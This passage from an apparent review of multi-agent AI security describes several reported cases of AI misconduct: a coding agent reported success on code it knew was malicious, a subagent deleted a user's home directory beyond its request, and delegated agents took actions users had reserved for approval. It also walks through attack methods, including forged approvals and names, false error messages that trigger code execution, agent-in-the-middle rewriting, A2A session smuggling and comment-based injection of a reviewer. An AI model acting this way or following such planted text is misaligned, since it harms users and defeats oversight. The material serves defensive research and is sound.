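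The crew could make this change itself if its configuration is in the repository it maintains, because the coder could use its token to edit the reviewer's role. A malicious page could lead the coder to weaken the reviewer, and the new role would remain after the page had left the coder's prompt. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists edits to configuration files as a risk because they affect later work.

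The shop can prevent this by keeping the configuration in a separate repository that the crew's token can't write to. If a staff member also has to approve changes there, an outsider's pull request is less likely to get through, but developers, who often adjust prompts, have to wait for approval. Version control makes an altered role easier to find and reverse than a false record in memory.

### Names that nobody verifies

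The frameworks treat a sender's name as ordinary data. An AutoGen message has a source field for it, CrewAI passes task outputs on as plain text, and LangGraph accepts any node name supplied with an edit to the saved state. Normally the framework's code fills in these labels, so a model can't directly change its own. But it can write "the manager has approved this package" in the body of a message, and the model that reads the message may treat the claim as true.

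For *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), Dantuluri and Sundi checked LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5 in August 2026 for eight controls on identity and authority, such as a traceable chain of delegation and permission checks outside the model. No framework provided any of them by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a LangGraph graph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells such controls, but they point out that the frameworks don't claim to be authorization systems.

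False names can mislead people as well as models. Nguyen and colleagues describe a compromised agent that attaches a trusted agent's identifier to its own results, so that a monitoring dashboard displays them under the trusted agent's name. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an attacker can also register an agent under a name similar to a trusted one, so that an orchestrator picks the wrong agent.

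Even when a reliable identifier is available, an agent may not check it every time, as ordinary code could. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 experiment (not the review of the same title by Truong-Le and colleagues), an attacker on the chat service Discord took the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent already knew the owner, it compared user IDs and refused. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. The agent accepted the display name and began to act on privileged requests such as a shutdown.

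### From a file reader to a code executor

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an agent that only reads files can cause another to run malicious code. A user asks the system to show a file, and the orchestrator passes the request to the file reader. The file contains malicious code and a false error message, which says that the file can only be opened by running it as a Python program. The file reader returns this text. The orchestrator mistakes the text for a genuine status report from the file reader and tells the code executor to run the file.

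In the main test, a web page led the agents to download such a file. Triedman and colleagues tried two wordings of the user's request and three error messages, and ran each combination ten times. They counted an attack as successful if the executor was about to run the malicious code.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
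| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems, but simple averages of these figures range from 48.5% to 76.5%.

The models' own caution gave little protection, although GPT-4o refused 72% of direct user requests to run malicious code and never complied with one, and standard prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the manager, which then ordered it to run the code. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* similarly reports that a model that refuses a harmful request on its own may carry it out when each agent sees only part of the context.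 Its teams of specialised agents did better on harmless tasks but were up to 3.8 times more vulnerable to attack.

These results are hard to apply to current systems. All four models are several generations old, CrewAI has since removed its code interpreter, and there doesn't seem to be a direct replication on newer models. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked it to, but that study is also more than a year old.

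More recent evidence shows large differences between models. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave agents invalid proofs of approval for actions such as a payment. Llama 4 Maverick requested the action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. However, an invalid approval differs from a false error message, so GPT-5.4 might still be vulnerable to the latter.

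### An agent in the middle

An attacker who can alter messages between agents doesn't need to compromise any of the agents. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* with an "agent in the middle", a model controlled by the attacker that reads every message sent to one victim agent and writes an instruction suited to the conversation. After each exchange, the model evaluates how well its last instruction worked and revises it. The attack doesn't change the victim's role, model or tools.

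The team ran the attack on AutoGen and Camel, mainly with GPT-4o. The goals included making the group of agents refuse every request, give altered answers to multiple-choice questions, or add a function to its code that scanned the names of a user's files. The attack succeeded in 41% to 99% of cases, depending on the goal, the task and how the agents were connected. The extra function got into the final code at least 73% of the time, probably because it didn't interfere with the code's real purpose.

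The attack's success also depended on the victim's position. In an AutoGen group where three agents debated biology questions, intercepting messages to the second speaker changed the answer in 43.9% of cases, compared with 95.3% for the last speaker. In the web shop's crew, the reviewer makes the final decision on a change, so messages to it need the most protection.

He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, the file-scanning function appeared in 76% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or chief product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer or the programmer. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its fixed goals and outputs for each phase. A simpler explanation is that the two executives don't take part in the coding phase.

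In the experiments, the attacker can already change messages. When all agents run in one process, as in the web shop's crew, the attacker would first have to control that process and could then do far more than edit messages. The attack is more realistic when agents run on separate servers. Encrypted and authenticated connections would stop an outsider from changing messages in transit, but a compromised server that legitimately forwards them could still change them.

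### Agents from other organisations

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations find and call one another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured file with its name, description, skills and address. An orchestrator puts the card's text into its model's prompt to decide whether to use the agent. If the web shop needed an outside agent to calculate sales tax, its manager agent would read descriptions written by unknown parties before calling any of their agents.

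According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), authentication and signatures are both optional in A2A. A signature proves who published an agent card and that nobody has changed it since, but a correctly signed card can still contain exaggerated claims about the agent's accuracy, false descriptions of its skills, or instructions to the orchestrator.

Few public agents use the protocol so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. They also built a checker that combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. But on a separate set of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%, so the checker's usefulness depends largely on the model.

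A card also can't show how an agent will behave once a conversation begins. In October 2025, Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks described "session smuggling", in which a malicious remote agent slips extra requests into a session before returning the expected answer. A2A makes this easier because both agents keep earlier messages, so the attacker can build trust and adapt over several turns.

Unit 42 demonstrated two attacks on a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not requested. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary. Two demonstrations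 are too few to estimate a success rate, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as in a typical LangGraph system.

### What a signature can prove

Cryptographic identity is a good solution to impersonation. If every agent signed its messages with its own private key and software checked the signatures, an outsider could not forge an order from the manager or alter one in transit. Look-alike names would also stop working if the software knew which key belonged to which agent.

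Signing messages doesn't help when the signer is malicious or passes on malicious content. The malicious research assistant could have signed every message, and so could Triedman's file reader, which was not malicious but passed on an attacker's text. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) makes a related distinction between authentication, which establishes who made a request, and authorization records, which establish whether the operation is permitted. For example, agreeing to prepare a draft does not give an agent permission to publish it.

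Requiring several signatures makes a false approval harder to obtain. Zhu and colleagues consider a $100 expense that nobody has really approved. The payment tool accepts an approval if it names the right action and amount, is recent enough, and has valid signatures from a sufficient group of signers. If 𝒬 is the set of all sufficient groups, the number of signers an attacker has to compromise is the size of the smallest one:

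κ = min |Q|, for Q in 𝒬

κ is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if any two of three signers must agree. These values hold only if the signers keep separate keys and the honest ones never sign unsupported false claims. The second condition is hard to meet in a crew with shared memory, because one poisoned record could persuade both the coder and the reviewer to sign, giving the attacker two signatures without compromising either agent's key.

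Once the attacker has enough signers, the check offers no protection. In a test of 80 tasks, Llama 4 Maverick requested every action supported by a false claim with enough signatures, and the tool carried out all of them. Stricter rules can also block useful work. With the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead with only 0.8% of the legitimate actions.

Evidence of authority may even make a model less careful. In a test of 24 tasks, authenticated delegation made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false. The increase was about the same when the claim was true, so the models relied on the claim more without becoming better at judging it. In a later test, showing only a verified identity did not have this effect. Claude still never acted on a false claim, Llama still almost always did, and Nemotron's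 rate fell from 50% to zero.

### Permission lost in delegation

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker, because a limit the user set may be lost as agents pass a task along. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 600 harmless office tasks. In each, the user asked for some work but required explicit approval for certain other actions, which the agents also had the tools to perform. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool to fax it.

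A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three, while the share of tasks completed rose by only 4.6 points. Systems with more levels also had more handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the increase. Networks of equal agents took reserved actions in less than 1% of tasks but completed fewer tasks.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shows how an attacker could exploit the same gap. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email, sent by a stranger, requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only allowed reading. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The tool can confirm which agent is calling but cannot trace the request back to the email.

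The damage depends on what the last agent's credentials allow. Xu and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent instead deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

Agents often get such broad access because it is convenient. A developer starts an agent from their own account, and its tools inherit whatever keys that account holds. A company may instead give one assistant broad access on behalf of all its staff. As Goel points out, employees can then use the assistant to read files they couldn't open themselves.

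Goel tested the first problem with a single GPT-5.1 agent. When the agent's environment contained secrets, the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, the agent exposed none in ten runs and still completed every task. In a separate scenario with malicious instructions in a repository, filtering the text reduced unsafe behaviour only from nine runs to five. Ten runs are few, but the difference makes sense because an agent can't leak a key it can't access, however an attacker words the request.

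### Narrow credentials and their costs

An agent still needs some access to do its work, so the usual proposal is to give it a token that covers one task and soon expires. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues such tokens. A person grants the first agent some authority. When that agent delegates work, the broker issues a new short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use and that grants no more authority than the delegating agent has. Before each tool call, the broker checks that the token is genuine, has not expired or been revoked, belongs to the caller and covers the action. It then records the chain of delegation back to the person.

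In the web shop, the manager could give the coder a token to edit one file on a separate branch of the repository for one hour. The researcher's token would allow only web searches, so an instruction on a web page couldn't make the researcher write code with its own tools. The record wouldn't prevent an attack, but if the coder made a suspicious change, it would help investigators find the cause faster by showing that the manager had delegated the task after a report from the researcher.

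In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 with the narrow tokens, compared with all 8,100 with one shared credential. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. These results mostly confirm that the code follows its design, since the tests included no live model and didn't connect the broker to the frameworks. Each check took 2.6 microseconds, so the main burden is setting up and running the identity service.

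A narrow token doesn't prevent misuse within its limits. If the coder may edit the order file, a false recommendation can still lead it to add a malicious package there. The broker also has to distinguish the agents reliably. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed in a test that a stolen token works if the thief can also present the victim's identity. Agents that share a process would probably share an identity, so the web shop would have to run the coder in a separate process for such tokens to protect it from the researcher's tools.

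A long test may run past its token's expiry, and renewing the token automatically would bring back much of the risk that expiry was meant to remove. Cancelling a token early helps only if the token is checked during the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that workers may keep running after their supervisor is shut down, so a change in permissions has to interrupt work already under way.

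The most serious drawback is blocked work. Xu and colleagues compared two ways to preserve a user's limits. The first passed a policy down the chain of agents, and each agent could only narrow it. This blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. An agent that delegates work can't always predict which permissions the next one will need. The second method compared each call with the user's original request, which reduced unauthorised actions for every model tested and lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker narrows authority at every step, as the first method does, and might have the same problem, but they didn't measure task completion.

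Checking against the original request also helps because text from a web page can't alter what the staff member wrote, even if it changes what the manager asks the coder to do. The check is less useful when the request is vague, because a request like "Keep the order system working" could justify almost any change to the code.

The tool or a gateway in front of it should enforce whatever rule the shop chooses, because models can't be relied on to do so. In the trials with invalid proofs, Llama and Nemotron requested more than half of the forbidden actions, but the payment tool carried out none of them. That result follows from the tool's design and holds only if there is no other way to make a payment. The task could also continue after a refusal. After each of 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the agent up-to-date information about the case, and it always chose a safe next step.

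Unit 42 recommends asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, through a channel that no model can write to, such as a push notification with fixed wording. The web shop could let the coder work freely on its own branch and require this confirmation before any code reaches the live order system. An attacker who impersonated the manager could still waste the coder's time, but would need a staff member's approval to change what customers use.

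## Insecure code generation

A staff member who approves the coder's changes has to judge whether the code is safe as well as whether it works. Code can be unsafe even when no attacker has influenced it.

### Accident, attack and missing isolation

"Insecure code" can mean that an agent accidentally writes vulnerable code in response to an honest request, or that an attacker gets malicious code into an agent's work. Some people also use the phrase when a framework runs code without adequate isolation, as CrewAI's old interpreter did when Docker was unavailable.

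| Event | Example in the web shop | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental vulnerability | An order search lets customers read other people's orders | Security tests and review before release |
| Malicious code | The coder's work gains a function that sends passwords to a stranger | Control over who can influence the code, and review |
| Missing isolation | Code in a test run can read the shop's credentials | A sandbox that fails closed |

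A sandbox protects the shop's server while the coder tests its work, but it doesn't remove vulnerabilities that the coder introduces by accident. The flawed search function does no harm until it is live on the shop's website, where attackers can exploit it.

### A function that passes its tests

Suppose the shop's staff ask for a page where customers can look up their orders by email address. The coder writes this function and two tests:

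```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = f"SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def test_find_orders(db):
    assert find_orders(db, "ana@example.com") == [(1, 30)]
    assert find_orders(db, "nobody@example.com") == []
```

Both tests pass, but the function inserts the address directly into the query text, as LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer did with its filter keys. A visitor could download every order by typing a quotation mark followed by SQL that makes the query's condition always true.

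The safe version sends the address to the database separately from the query text:

```python
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

This version passes the same two tests, so those tests don't distinguish it from the first. A third test with the valid address o'neil@example.com would have exposed the flaw, because the apostrophe causes an error in the first version.

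Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) found a similar mistake in a real project. The coding agent OpenHands was working on a bug that made Django, a Python web framework, produce invalid SQL. Django's developers fixed it by removing a sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and wrote its own SQL. It passed the values separately but inserted the field names directly into the SQL text.

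### Why agents write vulnerable code

Coding agents usually work until the tests pass, and most tests check only whether the code does what it is supposed to do. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 186 features of open-source Python projects, each of which programmers first wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed. The average feature has 67 functional tests and only 3.5 security tests. A typical project's tests would therefore give an agent little warning of a vulnerability.

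A request to a coding agent may also leave out security. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and admin controls, without specifying the security settings. They ran 33 exploit tests on the applications from 12 sessions. The scores depended mostly on the web framework, which suggests that the agents largely accepted its defaults.

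Sajadi and colleagues found only weak evidence of a link between vague requests and vulnerable patches. Of the bug reports and feature requests that led the model Llama 3.3 to write a vulnerable patch, 47.4% contained sample code, compared with 58.6% of all requests. The difference is statistically significant but explains almost nothing about which patches were vulnerable. Only 40% of the bug reports behind vulnerable patches described the expected behaviour, but the study gives no comparable figure for the other reports.

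In a crew, security information can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. The staff's request makes clear that customers will type into the order search, but if the manager asks the coder only for "a function that finds orders by email address", the coder may assume that the input comes from trusted staff.

This explanation is plausible, but no study seems to count the vulnerabilities caused by handoffs. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 studies and lists limited context length among the problems that hold such systems back, but that is a much broader problem. The closest evidence is the office experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which agents broke the user's limits more often when there were more levels of supervisors.

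### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents read a project's existing code to learn its conventions, and they can copy its weaknesses too. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the nearby code.

In the more controlled experiment, an agent wrote a small web application from a specification. The 96 tasks were made from 24 applications in four programming languages. The project folder was either empty or held up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need. These existing applications were either secure or vulnerable to the same kinds of attack that could affect the new one. The team then tested whether the agent's application worked and attacked it with prepared exploits.

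Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attempted each task three times. Compared with an empty folder, insecure neighbours lowered the share of working, secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. With 288 attempts per condition, a drop of two to five points for one model could be chance, but all three models moved in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap between secure and insecure neighbours, at 12.5 points.

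The other experiment used five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The team removed code that had once contained a known memory flaw and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. For example, in the smart card software OpenSC, GPT-5.6 Sol read a related file and copied its check on the length of a path. When the team removed the check from that file, the agent left it out too.

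The effect was much larger here. Across 20 pairs of tasks and five models, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the related code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%, and the smallest gap for any model was 25 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two newest models in the test, also copied flaws.

The real projects may show a larger effect because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task, but could ignore the neighbouring applications. But the team also chose tasks with closely related code elsewhere in the project. An automated search found similar code for only 253 of 804 candidates, and the team chose the final 20 from about 50 that it checked by hand. The 35-point gap therefore shows how strong copying can be when closely related code is available, not how much it matters in an average task.

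Instructing the agents to follow the project's existing style made copying worse. In the C and C++ projects, it raised the gaps from 25–49 points to 39–55. The instruction is common and usually sensible, and it helped when the neighbouring applications were secure. Flaws that could not occur in the new application had little effect, so the agents were copying specific patterns, not just writing worse code in a bad project.

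### Whether agents recognise their own flaws

Sun and colleagues also questioned three agents that had just written vulnerable C or C++ code. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the agent whether the code contained any bugs, and in another they asked why it had written the code that way.

| Model | Found the flaw when asked to review | Said it had followed similar vulnerable code | Warned the user without being asked |
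|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

The agents could usually find the flaw but had not used that ability while writing the code. This suggests that asking for a review is worthwhile, and it takes only one more question. However, the test covered only vulnerable code. An agent that reports bugs in everything would also score well, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms a reviewer would raise.

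An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may also be wrong. In this case the controlled comparison supports the explanation, because changing the related code changed what the agents wrote.

If a project accepts a copied flaw, later agents have one more bad example to follow. Sun and colleagues warn that this could make a code base steadily less secure, although they tested only single changes. This risk is a reason for the web shop to fix known weaknesses before giving the coder new work, since the fixes would also give the coder better examples.

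### Scores in 2025 and now

In SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, an agent has to rewrite a feature from a description that doesn't mention security. A solution counts as secure only if it also passes the functional tests. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, became well known for finding that the open-source agent SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 61% of tasks but only 10.5% securely. In the revised version, which has 186 tasks, the figures are 57% and 11.8%, so 79.3% of the working solutions were vulnerable.

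Those figures are now out of date. Endor Labs, a company that sells code security tools, has since run newer agents on the same tasks with some changes. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practices, leaves out a few tasks with unreasonably strict tests, and gives no credit for a known fix that the agent remembered or looked up. The table also includes two results for OpenAI models from another post by Compagna (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

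| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
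| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Claude Opus 4.6, tested in March 2026, wrote far more working code than Claude Sonnet 4, but the same share of each model's working code was vulnerable. That share had fallen sharply by September. It is nearly the same for the three best agents, so Fable 5.1 leads mainly because more of its solutions work.

The ranking also depends on how Endor Labs treats memorised answers. The fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. If remembered fixes counted, Opus 5 would lead with 46.4% and Fable 5.1 would have 41.3%. A language model makes the final decision on each suspected case of memorisation, so some of these corrections may be wrong.

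Only Fable 5.1 securely solved a task that shows how much a request can leave out. Home Assistant, a home automation program, needed a page for its error log, which could contain private data. The original developers had served the log as a plain file, and plain files skipped the login check. Fable 5.1 noticed this while reading the file-serving code and required a login to view the log.

The software around the model also affects the results. In Endor Labs' tests, GPT-5.5 ranked first for security in the code editor Cursor but tied for third in Codex. On another benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported that the best agent tested produced correct and secure solutions for only 23.8% of tasks.

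Every SusVibes task is one where a human programmer made a security mistake, so these percentages measure how agents perform where such mistakes are easy to make, not in ordinary programming.

### Why scanners and exploits give different counts

A static scanner reads code without running it and looks for risky patterns, such as a query assembled from text. It can check thousands of files for many kinds of weakness, but it also flags harmless code, so its counts are often too high. An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. A successful attack shows that the weakness is real, but these tests tend to miss flaws that nobody wrote an exploit for.

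Sajadi and colleagues show how much it matters to filter scanner findings. They compared patches by Llama 3.3 with those by human developers for about 21,000 issues from open-source Python projects. Three scanners checked each changed file, and the team kept only new findings in files that at least two scanners had flagged. One researcher then inspected the remaining findings.

| Stage | Llama 3.3 | Developers |
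|---|---|---|
| New scanner findings | 1,440 | 1,398 |
| In files flagged by at least two scanners | 185 | 17 |
| Confirmed by inspection | 135 | 12 |

Judging by raw alerts, the model's code looks about as safe as the developers' code. After filtering, the model's code has 11 times as many vulnerabilities. The filter probably also removed some real flaws that only one scanner could detect, so neither final count is complete.

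The team then examined published patches from four coding agents, all built on older models, for a smaller set of 2,294 issues. OpenHands had 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, SWE-Agent four, AutoCodeRover three and HoneyComb two, compared with two for the developers. The many helper files OpenHands left in the projects accounted for 122 of its 195 findings before inspection. Most of its confirmed vulnerabilities came from three issues, including one where its patch was more than 500,000 lines long. Because of these few extreme cases, the total is a poor measure of how often OpenHands introduces vulnerabilities, which affected only 11 issues, or 0.5%.

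*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate, with models writing vulnerable Python code 23% of the time even though the prompts asked for secure code. In 12.7% of cases, the code was vulnerable and also passed its tests. But the study counted code as vulnerable if one scanner, Semgrep, raised a single alert. The team also chose the prompts because those prompts had already led a model to write code that Semgrep flagged.

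The same paper has a better estimate for everyday use. The team ran Semgrep on 203 tasks taken from developers' real sessions with coding agents. In 22 of them (11%), the code change added at least one finding. Across all tasks, the changes added 53 findings and removed 21. Nobody checked these findings by hand, so the share of tasks that introduced a real vulnerability may be lower, unless Semgrep also missed many.

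| Study | Tasks | What counts as vulnerable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajadi and colleagues | Ordinary issues | Two scanners and a researcher agree | 0.1–0.5% of issues, by agent |
| Einstein and colleagues, real sessions | Ordinary requests | One scanner alert | 11% of tasks |
| Einstein and colleagues, selected prompts | Prompts that had produced alerts before | One scanner alert | 23% of attempts |
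| Zhao and colleagues | Features that people first wrote insecurely | A failed security test | 79.3% of working solutions |

The choice of tasks and the definition of a vulnerability probably explain most of this range, although the models also differ. A claim that agents write vulnerable code "most of the time" or "almost never" can be accurate for one of these measures and badly wrong for another.

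### Malicious code in a coding team

A crew can have a second agent check the code. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) tested how well this works against an attacker by comparing three teams built with AutoGen. One had only a coder, one added a tester, and one had a coder, a reviewer and a tester. Each team solved 164 short Python problems.

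The attacker in this experiment could change the coder's output directly, and added a function that reads a password file and sends it to an outside address. The attacker did this once in the single attack and after every new version in the continued attack. An attack succeeded if the function was still in the team's final code or if the reviewer approved it in the last round. The table gives averages from three trials with GPT-4.1 mini.

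| Team | Single attack succeeded | Continued attack succeeded | Model calls without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 92.5% | 100% | 347 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.4% | 6.7% | 529 |

The tester gave almost no protection because the added function didn't affect the test results. The reviewer rejected the function nearly every time, although the reviewer's instructions mentioned only correctness. Under the continued attack, the team with a reviewer made 1,153 calls, about seven times as many as a coder alone, but solved no more of the problems.

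Results from two smaller, older models overstate the tester's effectiveness. With Mistral 7B, the single attack succeeded against the coder and tester only 27.4% of the time, because Mistral's code usually failed its tests and the malicious function disappeared when the coder wrote a new version. Mistral's reviewer did little to stop the continued attack, which succeeded in 95% of attempts.

Bowers and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with a security agent that checked the final code once. With GPT-4.1 mini, this stopped every plain attack and wrongly rejected less than 1% of clean code. But attackers could mislead the agent with comments. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time when the comments claimed that the malicious lines were inactive, and 72% of the time when they gave false examples of how to classify code. A security agent reads the attacker's text like any other agent, so prompt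 injection can work on it too.

### Whether a reviewer reduces accidental flaws

A team that catches malicious code won't necessarily write code with fewer accidental vulnerabilities. The password-stealing function had nothing to do with the task, so a reviewer could reject it by asking what it was for. In the shop's order search, every line is there to find orders, and the flaw is in how the query inserts the address. To catch it, the reviewer has to know about SQL injection and consider who will use the page.

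The teams in the experiment also had few chances to make security mistakes, because the problems were short exercises, mostly calculations on numbers, lists and text, without a database, a login or other users. Real projects have thousands of lines of code, and Bowers and colleagues expect malicious code to be harder to find in them.

A direct test would give a model the same security-sensitive coding tasks twice, once alone and once with a reviewer, and count the confirmed vulnerabilities in each set of code. Both setups would get the same number of model calls, so that extra calls alone could not explain any improvement. No such experiment seems to have been published for CrewAI, LangGraph or AutoGen teams.

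The best available evidence on separate reviewers is indirect. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents found 64% to 76% of their own flaws when asked to review. A separate reviewer might do better because it isn't committed to the earlier choices, or worse if it compares the new code with the rest of the project and finds the same unsafe pattern there. Even when a reviewer finds a flaw, the coder still has to fix it without breaking something else.

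Older studies suggest that this second half can go wrong. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which GPT-4o frequently added vulnerabilities to safe parts of its own C code while trying to correct it. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so this may happen much less often now. A reviewer that keeps finding new objections can also cause endless revision.

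The reviewer is probably worth keeping for the web shop, but its instructions should name the security questions to ask, such as where each input comes from and who is allowed to see the result. The shop shouldn't count the reviewer's approval as evidence that the code is secure.

### Security instructions in the prompt

The easiest defence is to ask for secure code. In the backend experiment by Sun and colleagues, a general reminder to follow security best practices clearly improved the results of all three models. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results from 42% to 68% when the related code was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when it was secure. Even with the reminder, the agent still copied flaws.

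A warning against copying bugs from existing code had mixed effects. In the backend tasks, it brought Opus 5 back to the level it had reached in an empty folder, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the project's style. The warning apparently made agents rely less on all existing code, rather than avoid only the buggy parts.

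More specific security hints can reduce the amount of working code. Zhao and colleagues tried asking agents to identify likely weaknesses before starting, and tried telling them exactly which kind to avoid. Security improved, but the share of solutions that worked fell by about seven percentage points, so a developer who wanted code that was both secure and working would have gained little. The models in that test are more than a year old, and Fable 5.1's results show that an agent can follow a security instruction and still complete most tasks.

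Einstein and colleagues improved the instructions automatically. Their system, SecureForge, first collects harmless requests that lead a model to write code that Semgrep flags. It then rephrases them many times to get a wider range of examples. Let p(x) be the estimated chance that request x leads to flagged code. A rephrased request x′ replaces x with this probability:

min(1, p(x′) / p(x))

If the old request leads to flagged code 40% of the time and the new one 20% of the time, the system accepts the new one half the time. It therefore focuses mostly on requests that often lead to flagged code, but it can still move away from the original wording.

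In the last stage, a language model rewrites the standing instructions based on Semgrep's reports on the resulting code, and the system keeps the versions that work best. On new requests, the final instructions reduced the rate of vulnerable code by up to 48% and left the share of code that passed its tests almost unchanged. A plain request for secure code left more than 13% of the working code vulnerable. Creating the instructions cost about $150 per model on average.

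The instructions also helped on the 203 real tasks, where they raised the share of code that was both working and free of alerts by up to 13.5%. They did not reduce code injection or missing login checks, and the latter often depend on how a whole application fits together. Because SecureForge uses Semgrep both to write the instructions and to measure their success, some of the improvement may come from code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being any safer. A test with working exploits would settle whether the code is safer.

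### Scanners in the loop

A crew can also run a scanner on every change and send the alerts back to the coder. Einstein and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT models. Whenever the Semgrep scanner raised an alert, the model received the line number and tried again, up to 36 times. Some of the code written with ordinary prompts still had alerts after 30 retries, while a few retries with the SecureForge instructions gave a better result. Since each retry requires another model call, the scanner works best as a check on code that is already fairly good.

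Livshits describes a study by Yan and colleagues in which models that were good at following instructions repaired more flaws when another model explained the scanner's message to them. The shop's reviewer could explain each alert in a comment that refers to the affected function.

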